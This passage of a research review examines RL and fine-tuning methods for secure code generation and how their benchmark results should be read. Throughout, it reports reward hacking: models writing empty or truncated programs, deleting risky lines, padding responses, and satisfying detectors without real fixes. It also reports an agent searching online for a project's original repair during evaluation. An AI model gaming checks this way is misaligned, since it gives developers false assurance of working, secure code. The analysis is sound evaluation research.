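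This drop is surprisingly large, because functional tests pass both kinds of query and a test-only reward might be expected to leave their proportions roughly unchanged. The researchers do not explain it, but pasted queries may pass the tests slightly more often. A parameterized query fails if the program supplies its values in the wrong order or with the wrong type, whereas a pasted query already has each value in place. Reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in success into a strong preference, and nothing in a test-only reward counteracts that preference.

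The detector may overstate the drop. If a program converts a price to a number before pasting it into the query, an attacker can't insert a command through the price, but a strict detector might flag the code anyway. The drop was also much smaller on SecCodePLT+, where the 7-billion-parameter model's security rate fell only from 39% to 35%.

Even so, the finding matters beyond REAL because developers commonly use unit tests as the reward when training models to code. If the tests never include a hostile input, that training could lead a model to write less secure code while its benchmark scores improve. The experiment does not show how often this happens with the broader mix of tasks that commercial developers use.

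Rewarding security alone produced a perfect security rate on SafeSQL, but only 54 of the 85 programs (64%) worked. The original model's rate was 65%, so the reward did not measurably harm this model's ability to write working programs, though it also provided no incentive to improve it. The model did not collapse into writing empty programs, perhaps because of the penalty for code that does not run.

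The smallest model fared worse. On SecCodePLT+, its security rate rose from 36% to 93%, but the share of its programs that worked fell from 12.8% to 7.3%. In the MyPy experiment, 99.8% of its programs passed the checker, but the share that worked fell from 20% to 4%. Trivial answers increase a weak model's reward more, because its real attempts receive so little.

### Security tests in place of the detector

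The same detector supplied the reward and produced all these security rates, so a 100% rate on SafeSQL means only that the trained model no longer writes anything the detector flags.

An independent check was available, since both datasets include security unit tests. Yao and colleagues used these tests for a different purpose. They trained a second set of models with the security tests in place of the detector, keeping the rest of the method, and compared the two sets:

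| 7-billion-parameter model | Passes functional tests | No flaw found by detector | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+, rewarded by security tests | 63.4% | 47.0% | 31.7% |
| SecCodePLT+, rewarded by detector | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% |
| SafeSQL, rewarded by security tests | 84.7% | 89.4% | 76.5% |
| SafeSQL, rewarded by detector | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

The researchers conclude that the detector is the better reward. But the security column counts programs that pass the detector, so only the models trained with the detector as the reward were graded by the standard they had trained on. Grading with the security tests instead might have reversed the order. The 36-point gap on SecCodePLT+ could mean that the tests missed many flaws, or that the detector flags many safe programs.

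The functional results don't have this bias, and they favour the detector in all six comparisons (three model sizes on two datasets). The difference is large for the smallest model on SafeSQL (76% against 46%) but about one program for the largest model. A detector may be easier to learn from because it can reward a placeholder even when the program fails its tests for another reason.

The table's results for models rewarded by security tests are better evidence of a real security gain than REAL's own results. The detector is a different kind of check from those tests, so an improvement on it is unlikely to come only from exploiting the reward. On SafeSQL, the detector passed 89% of the largest model's programs, compared with 6% when only functional tests supplied the reward. For the 3-billion-parameter model, training with security tests raised the rate from 46% to 88%. On SecCodePLT+, which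 covers many more types of flaw, the largest model's gain was much smaller, from 39% to 47%, or 13 programs.

REAL also lacks a comparison with best-of-n sampling, in which an unchanged model writes several answers and a ranker keeps the best one. Kadam re-tested training methods against best-of-n sampling on newer models and found that the methods clearly beat it only on the issue counts of their own analyzers.

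### PurpCode

With REAL, the model learns which code is secure from its scores alone. *PurpCode*, a project at the University of Illinois, first teaches the model the rules explicitly and then applies reinforcement learning. Its team won the defenders' side of the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a 2025 competition in which university teams attacked and defended coding models. The models had to write secure code and also refuse to help with cyberattacks.

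In the first stage, rule learning, the model receives a programming request and the relevant security rules. Each rule explains a weakness and gives a bad and a good example. For a program that loads a YAML configuration file, the model should reason that `yaml.load` can be dangerous and choose `yaml.safe_load`. The researchers sample eight answers per request, keep one that passes the automatic checks, and fine-tune the model on it. The fine-tuning examples leave out the detailed rules, so the model has to learn to recall them.

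The second stage uses about 78,000 security prompts that a language model wrote to provoke flawed code. The reward comes from Amazon's CodeGuru, which has 131 documented checks for Python. The training also includes ordinary programming problems with unit tests to preserve the model's coding ability. Unlike in REAL, the tests and the analyzer apply to different tasks, so nothing checks whether the code written for a security prompt works.

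The update uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no second network to predict the reward. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and GRPO compares each answer with the others:

```text
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

The researchers noticed early on that a model could earn the full reward by writing no code. They changed the reward to 1 for secure code, 0 for flawed code, and 0.8 for a refusal without code. Refusals still earn most of the reward because some prompts ask for harmful or deliberately insecure programs.

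This reduces the incentive to write nothing but doesn't remove it. Suppose a secure program earns 1, a refusal earns 0.8, and two other answers earn 0. The group average is 0.45, and the advantage is +1.21 for the secure program and +0.77 for the refusal. Training therefore makes both more likely, but the refusal less strongly. Refusing has a higher expected reward than trying whenever the model's code has less than an 80% chance of passing CodeGuru. The other training tasks counteract this by rewarding useful answers to harmless questions.

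That seems to have been enough. XSCode is a set of 589 harmless requests that use words associated with vulnerabilities. The share of these requests that the 32-billion-parameter model answered with code that passed CodeGuru's checks rose from 87% to 94%.

The effect on security depends heavily on the grader:

| | Original model | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
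| **14 billion parameters** | | | |
| CyberSecEval, graded by CodeGuru | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| CodeLMSec, graded by CodeQL | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CWEval in Python, joint rate | 48% | 52% | 52% |
| **32 billion parameters** | | | |
| CyberSecEval, graded by CodeGuru | 64.8% | 68.5% | 80.8% |
| CodeLMSec, graded by CodeQL | 29.2% | 71.4% | 94.8% |
| CWEval in Python, joint rate | 40% | 40% | 48% |

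CodeLMSec is a collection of prompts that tend to produce vulnerable code. The gains on it are encouraging because CodeQL checked the code, while CodeGuru supplied the reward. The models are therefore unlikely to have learned only to avoid CodeGuru's particular rules. Training used only Python, yet the 32-billion-parameter model's security rate on CyberSecEval rose in all eight languages tested.

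CodeLMSec doesn't check whether programs work, so a model can score very well on it without writing working code. *PurpCode* also trained the 14-billion-parameter model with SafeCoder, and the resulting model scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec but only 20% on CWEval. It refused or failed to answer about three-quarters of a set of harmless security requests. ProSec scored only 52.1% on CodeLMSec but had the highest CWEval score of all, 56%.

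The joint rate on CWEval changed little. The percentages are consistent with 25 tasks, so both stages together added one passing program at 14 billion parameters and two at 32 billion. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and a test this small could miss a moderate improvement.

The competition version of *PurpCode* includes a comparison with other companies' models that the later table of results omits:

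| | CyberSecEval, graded by CodeGuru | CWEval in Python, joint rate |
|---|---|---|
| PurpCode, 32 billion parameters | 80.8% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.5% | 84% |

PurpCode, the model trained against CodeGuru, led by 13 points when scored with CodeGuru and trailed by at least 28 when scored with CWEval's tests. The researchers attribute the CWEval result to PurpCode's weaker general coding ability, which is plausible because it started from an older and smaller model. PurpCode still produced fewer working, secure programs than the other two models.

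What CodeGuru counts as a security problem also matters. Over three competition rounds, only 35 types of problem appeared in the code of PurpCode's 8-billion-parameter entry, and the three most common types made up 47% to 66% of the findings in each round. One of the most frequent was the resource leak, such as opening a file without ensuring that it gets closed. A leak can slow down or crash a program, which an attacker can sometimes exploit, but learning to close files is little evidence that a model will prevent SQL injection.

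It is also hard to tell how much reinforcement learning achieved by itself. The researchers tried it without rule learning only in a preliminary run, which they judged ineffective because the original model's security reasoning was not good enough for the reward to reinforce.

### Other ways to satisfy an analyzer

Another team in the same competition ran into several forms of reward hacking. In *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*, Naik, Xie and colleagues trained a model to repair another model's code. Their first reward gave 1 if CodeGuru found no problem in the repaired code, 0 if it found one, and −1 if the model returned no valid code. The model quickly learned to make trivial repairs, such as deleting the whole program.

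The team first tried to prevent this by rewarding repairs that resembled a reference solution. The deletions stopped, but the model learned little, because a program usually has many valid repairs and the reward was based on only one. The model fixed 58.5% of vulnerable programs from the competition. Next, the team had a language model rate how thorough each repair was and how well it preserved the program's function. The fix rate rose to 82%, but the average response grew from 522 to 1,122 tokens, and some responses repeated the same text until they reached the length limit. The team then added penalties for length.

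Their final version, which also trained on difficult examples from a model rewarded for defeating the repairer, fixed 85% of vulnerable programs from the last competition round, up from 46% before reinforcement learning. Its results on a set of ordinary coding problems did not change. As in REAL, the same analyzer supplied the reward and judged the result, so the 85% is the share of vulnerable programs in which CodeGuru no longer found a problem.

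Kadam's review of 628 studies lists trivial code as one result of optimizing a single automatic measure of quality. To discourage such code, Wu and colleagues, who use a learned detector, reward programs for staying close to the original length.

Functional tests are the most direct remedy, but the re-runs of SafeCoder and ProSec suggest that the tests must cover the same programs that the security check scores.

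### A pilot with nothing to penalize

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, tried to solve a different problem with combined rewards. A small model may fail every test on a hard task, and then a reward based on tests gives it nothing to learn from. They therefore gave partial credit for progress:

| Stage reached | Functional score |
|---|---|
| Does not parse | 0 |
| Parses | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
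| Prints something | 0.6 |
| Passes some or all tests | 0.6 to 1 |

The total reward is 60% functional score and 40% security score, which comes from Bandit. Partial credit makes learning easier, but it also raises the reward for trivial programs. An empty Python program gets a functional score of 0.4 because it parses and runs, and a security score of 1 because it triggers no Bandit warnings. Its total reward is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64, which is higher than the 0.60 for a program that passes every test but gets the lowest security score.

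The pilot fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B on programming-contest problems and then trained several versions with PPO. Each version wrote 20 programs for the final test. The best version wrote 12 that parsed, up from 9 before reinforcement learning, and one of those 12 passed at least one test. Another version wrote only 3 that parsed.

Bandit found no problems in any of these programs, including those the model wrote before reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore can't show whether the reward improves security, as Sijwali and Saha acknowledge. When every program gets the same security score, the score has no effect on which programs PPO reinforces.

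Contest problems are a poor place to look for vulnerabilities because most only require a program to read some numbers and print others, with no database or web page for an attacker to reach. Broken code probably also explains part of the perfect score, since 11 of the fine-tuned model's 20 programs did not parse. In the researchers' earlier comparison of three larger models, StarCoder2-7B had the highest share of programs without security findings (99.7%), but only 20.2% of its programs were valid Python.

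## Reinforcement learning with learned detectors and executed attacks

REAL and PurpCode trained on Python, where an analyzer can check a function without compiling it. Wu and colleagues wanted a reward for their method, SecCoderX, that would also work for C, C++, Java and JavaScript. Static analyzers often need complete programs that compile, and they cover only a fixed list of CWEs, so a flaw outside the list doesn't lower the model's reward. Tools such as CodeQL are also too slow to check so many programs. In SecCoderX, the model goes through up to 24,000 tasks five times and writes ten answers to each task every time, which makes about 1.2 million programs to check.

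SecCoderX gets its reward from a language model trained to detect vulnerabilities. A later method, SecureVibe, runs the code and attacks it.

### SecCoderX: tasks built from known flaws

SecCoderX begins with PrimeVul and R2Vul, two collections of vulnerable and repaired code that researchers normally use to train and test detectors. Because the collections don't include requests that would lead someone to write the code, Wu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to list several kinds of project in which code similar to each vulnerable snippet might appear. A function that pastes input into a query, for example, could belong to a login service, an administrator's page or a reporting tool. For each project, a language model then wrote a task, in a randomly chosen programming language, that was likely to lead to code with the same CWE. This produced the 24,000 tasks, which cover 24 CWEs and five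 programming languages.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their 8-billion-parameter detector on GPT-4.1's explanations of why code was or wasn't vulnerable, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. Fine-tuning on the labels without the explanations made the detector less accurate than the model it started from.

The detector had a precision of 59% on benchmarks, and it looks only for the CWE that the task targets. For example, on a task that targets SQL injection, an invoice lookup that uses a placeholder in its query gets a full score even if it never checks who is requesting the invoice.

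Writing unit tests for 24,000 tasks would be expensive, so the reward never checks whether a program works. It compares each program with the answer that the model gave to the same task before training:

```text
reward = format + safety + length
         + safety × length × (1 + similarity)

format      1 if the answer marks off its code correctly, otherwise 0
safety      2 if the detector finds no flaw, otherwise 0
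length      1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer
              than the original answer
            −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter
            −2 otherwise
similarity  0 to 1, from comparing the two programs' syntax trees
```

The syntax-tree comparison ignores the names of variables and looks only at structure. These are the scores for four possible answers:

| Answer | Format | Safety | Length | Last term | Reward |
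|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, normal length, similarity 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.6 | **7.6** |
| Insecure, normal length | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **2** |
| Empty, no flaw found, similarity 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 | **−3** |
| Secure, 60% longer, similarity 0.8 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −7.2 | **−6.2** |

The formula fixes the problem that the empty program was the best answer under REAL's detector-only reward. But the last row shows that it can also penalize secure code. If a ten-line function needs six more lines to become secure, the repaired version scores far below the flawed one. Most repairs are shorter than that, and a placeholder adds no lines, but adding a missing authorization check could easily take six.

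The original answer is also an imperfect standard, because Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs averaged only 57 out of 100 for functionality on the security tasks before training. Keeping new programs close to the originals can preserve working code, but it provides little incentive to fix functional errors.

### SecCoderX's results

For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the average security rate on two benchmarks rose from 47.6% to 54.0%. The average joint score, which gives partial credit for partly working programs, rose from 32.5 to 35.8. The improvement of about 10% that Wu and colleagues advertise is relative to the original score, and the absolute gain is 3.4 points.

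The averages hide a difference between CyberSecEval, where a static analyzer and a language model did the grading, and CWEval, which runs tests.

| | CyberSecEval, security rate | CyberSecEval, joint score | CWEval, security rate | CWEval, joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64.5% → 73.6% | 21.0 → 25.8 | 23.5% → 24.4% | 19.0 → 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 62.4% → 68.7% | 26.5 → 29.5 | 32.8% → 42.0% | 30.4 → 34.3 |
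| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.5% → 69.4% | 32.0 → 37.3 | 33.6% → 38.7% | 32.9 → 34.3 |

These gains are smaller than REAL's on its own detector, where it scored perfectly, but they are better evidence because neither benchmark uses the detector that supplied the reward. The CWEval percentages are consistent with a set of 119 tasks, which would mean 6 more secure programs for the largest model, 11 for the smallest and 1 for CodeLlama, whose joint score fell slightly.

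SecCoderX's main achievement is that it did not make the models worse at programming. It raised the average joint score for all three models, while SafeCoder and ProSec lowered it in the same experiments. With SecCoderX, functionality on the security tasks stayed within about two and a half points of the original, and the largest model's HumanEval+ score rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

Wu and colleagues then removed one part of the reward at a time. Their figures are averages over both benchmarks and match the 7-billion-parameter model:

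| Reward | Security rate | Functionality score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.6% | 57.3 | 32.5 |
| Full reward | 54.0% | 56.3 | 35.8 |
| Without the detector | 48.1% | 59.7 | 33.2 |
| Without length | 48.3% | 57.1 | 33.5 |
| Without similarity | 56.0% | 50.8 | 36.4 |
| Without format | 55.4% | 54.6 | 36.4 |

The security rate barely rises without the detector. More surprisingly, the gain also almost disappears when the detector is kept but the length limit is removed. Wu and colleagues suggest that the limit keeps the model searching for small repairs to its original answer. Alternatively, a model without the limit may find programs that pass the detector but fail the benchmarks, which would be a form of reward hacking. Comparing the detector's results with those of CWEval's tests on the same programs would help to decide between these explanations.

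Removing similarity or format raised the joint score by about half a point, which is too little to mean much without margins of error. Removing similarity lowered functionality by more than five points but raised security enough to make up the loss.

### SRCode: rewards for individual tokens

Like REAL, SecCoderX gives one score to a whole program. SRCode, the method with token-level rewards that Quan and colleagues published in the same month, relies on a second language model, the teacher, to mark the tokens that implement a defence and to decide whether the program contains a vulnerability. Each token's reward is:

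```text
token reward = ordinary reward
               + α          if the teacher marked the token as a defence
               − penalty/L  if the program is vulnerable
```

L is the number of tokens in the program, and the penalty depends on how many flaws the teacher finds and how serious they are. Suppose α is 0.1, the penalty is 1, and a vulnerable 100-token program includes an eight-token check on input size. Each token in the check gets 0.1 − 0.01 = +0.09, and every other token gets −0.01. The model can therefore learn to keep the check even though the program as a whole failed. The training algorithm, a version of PPO, also passes some of a token's reward back to the tokens just before it.

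However, a fixed reward per token could let a model raise its score by adding checks that the program doesn't need. With these illustrative values, a vulnerable program with 15 marked tokens earns 1.5 for its defences and loses only 1 for its flaw.

Quan and colleagues tested these rewards on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with and without SRCode's first stage, which trains the model to find and repair flaws. Their joint rates for CWEval's C and C++ tasks correspond to these numbers of programs out of 52:

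| | No reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward | Token-level rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the find-and-repair stage | 15 | 14 | 18 |
| After the find-and-repair stage | 17 | 16 | 20 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning lost one program in each row, and token-level rewards beat the ordinary reward by four programs. The pattern is consistent, but four programs is a small margin. With the full method, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B improved by four programs (25.0% to 32.7%) and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by only one (21.2% to 23.1%). The training did not lower any of the three models' scores on two general coding tests.

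Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited by the teacher's knowledge of security. The teacher's task is also harder than that of an ordinary detector, which gives one verdict per program, because the teacher must judge individual parts of the code. In C, for example, a size check doesn't protect a copy operation that runs before it. If the teacher marks the check anyway, it trains the model to write code that looks careful but may not be secure.

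### SecureVibe: running the code

A test avoids this problem because it checks what the program does. If a security test requests another customer's invoice and gets it, the authorization check is missing or broken, regardless of how the code looks. Tests can also cover flaws spread over several files. A Semgrep rule flags a web server that listens for outside connections as risky, but the server passes the tests as long as it resists the attacks.

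Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, used tests of this kind to train a coding agent based on Qwen 3.5, an open model with 35 billion parameters. The agent receives a request for a feature or a complete web backend, with a general reminder to write secure code but no hint about the particular flaw to avoid. It reads files, edits them and runs commands, and when it finishes, hidden tests determine the reward:

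| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No code submitted | −1 |
| Submitted changes cannot be applied to the project | −0.75 |
| Fails the functional tests | −0.5 |
| Works, but fails a security test | 0.5 |
| Works and passes the security tests | 1 |

An empty program now scores well below a working but insecure one, whereas REAL's reward could give them the same score. A program that resists every attack but doesn't work also gets −0.5, so breaking a feature to make it safe doesn't raise the agent's reward.

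SecureVibe uses GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. If two of four attempts are secure and the other two work but are insecure, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The insecure attempts are below average, with an advantage of −1, so they become less likely. But if none is secure and only two work, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The two working programs then have an advantage of +1 and become more likely, even though they are insecure. On tasks where the agent never writes a secure program, this training therefore has the same effect as a reward based only on functional tests, which sharply reduced security in one of REAL's experiments.

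The agent's success rate therefore matters. About 30% of its attempts at web backends earned the full reward, but only 15% of those at features in real projects did. For unrestricted file uploads (CWE-434), where an attacker can upload a program and have the server run it, no attempt succeeded during training.

Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,648 examples from a larger model, MiniMax M2.7. The examples included secure programs, predictions of which CWEs a feature might introduce, and tests that distinguish a vulnerable version from a secure one. They also tried a second method of training from the fine-tuned model, which they call hint-guided training. GPT-5.6 Sol, which has access to the security tests, writes detailed hints about the attack. The model being trained processes its own attempt with and without the hints, and training moves its probabilities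 without hints towards those with them. The model can therefore learn even when every attempt fails.

### What SecureVibe gained

The paper's abstract reports gains of 6.9 percentage points on BaxBench and 11.5 on SusVibes, the benchmark of feature requests from Zhao and colleagues. The two figures come from different methods and different kinds of test set. The first is the gain in joint rate over the original model on all of BaxBench, after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The second comes from hint-guided training and covers only the 78 SusVibes tasks with CWEs that were absent from the training data. On those tasks, the results correspond to these numbers of programs:

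| Training | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 6 |
| Fine-tuning | 24 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 26 | 12 |
| Fine-tuning and hint-guided training | 30 | 15 |

The secure share of working programs rose from 6 of 16 to 15 of 30, so much of the gain came from more programs working. That is still useful to developers, but the 11.5-point gain only partly reflects greater attention to security by the agent. Reinforcement learning added two working and secure programs to the total after fine-tuning. It added more on the 140 BaxBench tasks with unfamiliar CWEs, where the number of working and secure programs rose from 15 to 19 after fine-tuning and to 25 after reinforcement learning.

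The paper also reports results on 520 tasks that it describes as held out, drawn from the collections used for training. The reinforcement learning stage appears to have used the same 520 tasks, so BaxBench and SusVibes are better evidence. Neither shares tasks with the training data, and both grade code by running tests. However, part of the training set resembles BaxBench because it came from a tool that automatically generates BaxBench-style tasks.

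Running code makes training much harder to set up because every task needs a working copy of the project and tests for both function and security. Wang and colleagues took their feature requests from a collection of 1,000 repaired vulnerabilities. Only 230 of these came with an environment that could run the code, and they ended up with 200 tasks. They had 760 tasks in total, compared with SecCoderX's 24,000. Each attempt can run to many thousands of tokens as the agent explores a project, and the experiments needed eight Nvidia B200 graphics cards.

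Agents can also find shortcuts that a model writing a single function can't. On SusVibes, the agent often searched online for the project's original repair, so Wang and colleagues blocked those searches during evaluation. Another problem is that a test can be too narrow. If the test for a file-upload feature tries only one dangerous file type, a program that blocks just that type gets the full reward.

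### Whether models already know how to write secure code

Wu and colleagues concluded that language models already have the knowledge needed to write secure code, and that a suitable reward is enough to bring it out. Their experiment can't establish this, because the model would also have improved if it had learned something new from a million scored programs.

Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, directly tested what models know about secure programming. They had a language model turn 456 rules from two standard guides, OWASP's and CERT's, into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. The questions cover what each rule requires, why breaking it is dangerous, how to follow it and when it applies. Across the four models tested, the lowest average on either guide was 86.2%. Qwen2.5-14B answered 95.5% of the OWASP questions correctly, but only 41.2% of the programs it wrote for CWEval both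 worked and were secure.

Security training barely changed these scores. After training with SafeCoder, the same model stayed within one point of its original score, and PurpCode's version scored slightly lower on the OWASP questions, at 93.7%. So these methods don't improve the model's knowledge of the rules. The scores may overstate what a model can use while programming, because recognizing a correct answer is easier than remembering a rule unprompted. The models scored lowest on questions about why the C and C++ rules matter, so they know less about memory errors than about web application security.

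Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *SecPI*, provide a stronger test because their method has no vulnerability reward at all. It trains reasoning models in three steps:

1. A language model goes through an ordinary collection of programming problems and picks out those whose solutions could contain a vulnerability. This left 1,327 Python problems.
2. DeepSeek R1, a larger reasoning model, solves each problem with a prompt that asks it to list the CWEs that might apply, draft the code, and then check and revise it.
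3. The researchers fine-tune another model on R1's reasoning and code but leave out the prompt, so that the model learns to reason about security without a request.

They kept one answer per problem and did not use a detector to select the secure ones. Training a 32-billion-parameter model this way cost less than $100. The joint rates on CWEval show how much of the improvement came from the prompt alone:

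| Model | Original | With the structured prompt, no training | After SecPI, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2% | 60.7% | 62.2% |
| Llama 70B-D | 40.8% | 46.7% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 14B-D | 29.6% | 32.9% | 37.1% |
| Qwen 32B-D | 46.9% | 48.1% | 54.1% |

For QwQ, the result strongly supports the idea of latent knowledge. A prompt that names no particular flaw produced 12.5 of the 14 points without any change to the model. Training QwQ on its own reasoning instead of R1's also raised its joint rate, by 8.6 points. Training on problems unrelated to security, solved with the same prompt, raised it by 7.6 points, so the habit of looking for flaws matters in addition to the examples. However, training on contest-style problems lowered the rate by 2.3 points.

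The results differed for Qwen 32B-D, whose joint rate rose by only 1.2 points with the prompt and 0.7 points with training on its own reasoning. Training on reasoning from a stronger model, either R1 or QwQ, raised it by about 7 points. With the prompt alone, 76% of its working programs were secure, up from 63%, but fewer of its programs worked. The model could evidently add defences but often broke the program in doing so. For this model, SecPI may have passed on some of the stronger model's skill as well as bringing out skill it already had.

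The researchers also trained QwQ only on problems involving injection flaws and tested it on memory errors, then did the reverse. Security improved in both cases, but the paper's figures for the size of the gains conflict, so only their direction is reliable. Learning to look for one group of flaws evidently helped with the other, which is hard to explain if the model had only memorized repairs, as SafeCoder's models seem to have done.

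SecPI lowered QwQ's score on LiveCodeBench, a test of general programming, from 59.4% to 52.6%. On CWEval, the share of programs that worked fell from about 84% to 71%, as implied by the joint rate and the secure share of working programs. That secure share rose from 58% to nearly 88%, so the joint rate still increased. The gain on BaxBench was much smaller, from 18.4% to 22.0%.

Other experiments help identify what information models lack. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, a general request for secure code produced secure programs only 33.9% of the time, but an analysis of the CWEs relevant to each task raised this to 91.2% without any training. These figures measure only security, so some of the secure programs may not have worked. For SecureVibe's agent, which worked on larger projects, naming the CWE barely improved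 security, but describing the exact input an attacker would use and how the program should respond clearly improved it.

Wang, Peng and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. Among 166 working solutions it wrote for SusVibes, those with a defence against the relevant flaw were much more likely to pass the security test, but those with any security measure at all were no more likely to pass than those without one. Another run of GPT-5.6 Sol classified the solutions, so the comparison depends on the accuracy of its classifications. The model evidently has less trouble recognising that input can be dangerous than working out how an attacker could misuse a particular function.

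A reward can make a model write secure code more reliably if the model sometimes does so already. If it never does, as with SecureVibe's file uploads, there is no success to reward. On file uploads in BaxBench, hint-guided training did better than reinforcement learning. The hints came from a stronger model that had access to the security tests.

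## Independent re-tests with unit tests and exploits

Most results for secure-code training come from the people who invented the method being tested. Wu et al. and Quan et al. each re-ran SafeCoder, but both groups were promoting rival methods. Two larger re-tests come from researchers with no training method of their own.

*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) had already found this problem in a smaller test. It compared SVEN with CodeGen, the model SVEN started from, on 33 prompts covering the nine CWEs in SVEN's training data. On 11 prompts, SVEN's security rate was at least as high as CodeGen's, but a smaller share of its programs were both secure and correct. One of these prompts concerned cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which an attacker plants a script in a web page that other people will open. SVEN's security rate on it was 100%, against 22.8% for CodeGen, but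 only 4% of SVEN's programs were both secure and correct, against 18% of CodeGen's. In one case, SVEN was more likely than CodeGen to leave SQL queries unfinished.

### Four methods on the same tasks

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, tested four methods on more than 2,000 Python tasks. SVEN and SafeCoder train the model. The other two methods leave it unchanged:

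- CodeGuard+ adds security advice to the prompt and changes how the model picks each token, favouring tokens that lead to secure code.
- PromSec runs Bandit on the model's answer, has a second network repair the code, and turns the repaired code into a new prompt. It repeats this until Bandit finds nothing.

The researchers applied the methods to five open models, including CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and also tried PromSec on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They ran unit tests on every program and scanned it with three static analyzers, CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer. The joint rate is the share of programs that passed all their tests and raised no alarm from any of the three analyzers.

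Half of the tasks came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 ordinary programming tasks with unit tests, and half from SecCodePLT+, which has 1,201 security-related tasks in this version. SecCodePLT+ is the weaker benchmark because a language model wrote its tests, using the outputs of reference solutions as the right answers. Even GPT-4o passed all the tests on only 8.7% of the tasks, so either the tasks are very hard or many tests reject acceptable programs.

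The security rate depended mostly on the analyzer. For Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder on BigCodeBench, it was 98.8% according to CodeQL, 74.8% according to Bandit and 65.4% according to Bearer. CodeQL passed nearly every program from every model, with or without security training, probably because the programs were isolated functions with no callers for it to trace data from. Its results therefore left little room to show an improvement. Bearer's figure may be too low, because its most common finding, with 200 cases, was outdated cryptography, which is sometimes harmless.

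On BigCodeBench, every method except CodeGuard+ lowered the joint rate substantially. CodeGuard+ raised it for CodeLlama and Mistral but lowered it for two other models. CodeGuard+ had an unfair advantage because Dai and colleagues chose its security advice after seeing which flaws the analyzers had found in the original model's code.

The conference version of the study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2026), states that many of the techniques degrade the original model's performance by more than 50%. The largest losses were limited to particular models and benchmarks. SVEN and SafeCoder more than halved the already very low share of CodeLlama's programs that worked on SecCodePLT+. PromSec more than halved the joint rates of Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on BigCodeBench. PromSec doesn't train the code model, so training is not the only cause of such losses.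 It keeps changing the prompt until the resulting code passes an analyzer, and a program that does less gives the analyzer less to flag.

### How working programs stopped working

Dai and colleagues then examined individual programs. Their percentages for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite imply that the original model wrote 368 working programs on BigCodeBench, and that the analyzers flagged 146 of them and passed the other 222. The table counts the tasks on which each method replaced a working program with a broken one that the analyzers did not flag. The researchers read all of these broken programs that had replaced flagged ones to find out what had gone wrong.

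| | SVEN | SafeCoder | CodeGuard+ | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged before, now broken (of 146)** | **69** | **20** | **31** | **63** |
| Risky lines missing | 52 | 12 | 21 | 58 |
| Nonsense | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Code for a different task | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Still vulnerable, but no alarm | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Other, such as a missing import | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Not flagged before, now broken (of 222)** | **132** | **63** | **88** | **155** |

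In 143 of the 183 cases in the first row, the new program left out the lines with the flaw. One task asked for a function that creates files containing random numbers. The original model's function worked but let an attacker choose a folder outside the permitted one. With CodeGuard+, the model wrote only the import statements and the first line of the function. Some of the nonsense was just the word "task" repeated.

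A security rate counts all of these programs as successes. The last row is worse for developers, because those programs had no detected flaw to begin with. SafeCoder did the least damage of the four, but it still broke 63 such programs.

Some of these losses might be due to chance, since a model can succeed at a task once and fail on a second attempt, and the analysis doesn't include a second run of the unchanged model for comparison. But chance can't explain the missing lines or the fall in the joint rate over the whole benchmark.

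### Vulnerabilities the analyzers missed

To check the analyzers themselves, Dai and colleagues inspected a random sample of the programs that Mistral wrote with SVEN on SecCodePLT+. At least two of them examined each reported vulnerability. Their published counts cover 42 programs, exactly half of them vulnerable:

| Detector | Vulnerable programs flagged (of 21) | Sound programs flagged (of 21) |
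|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (language model) | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (language model) | 21 | 21 |

CodeQL missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs, a recall of about 10%. Firouzi and Ghafari measured its recall at 34% on code from GPT-4o, so CodeQL may do especially badly on isolated functions like these. The language models were no more useful. Llama flagged every program, and Qwen reported that one program leaked secrets into a log when the program did no logging.

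The researchers' labels are debatable too. In their main example of a flaw that CodeQL overlooked, the task is to run a backup script whose name the user supplies, and the program passes that name to the shell. They count this as command injection (CWE-78) because the program doesn't check the script for malicious commands. But the task requires running the user's script, so whether this is a vulnerability depends on who is allowed to call the function.

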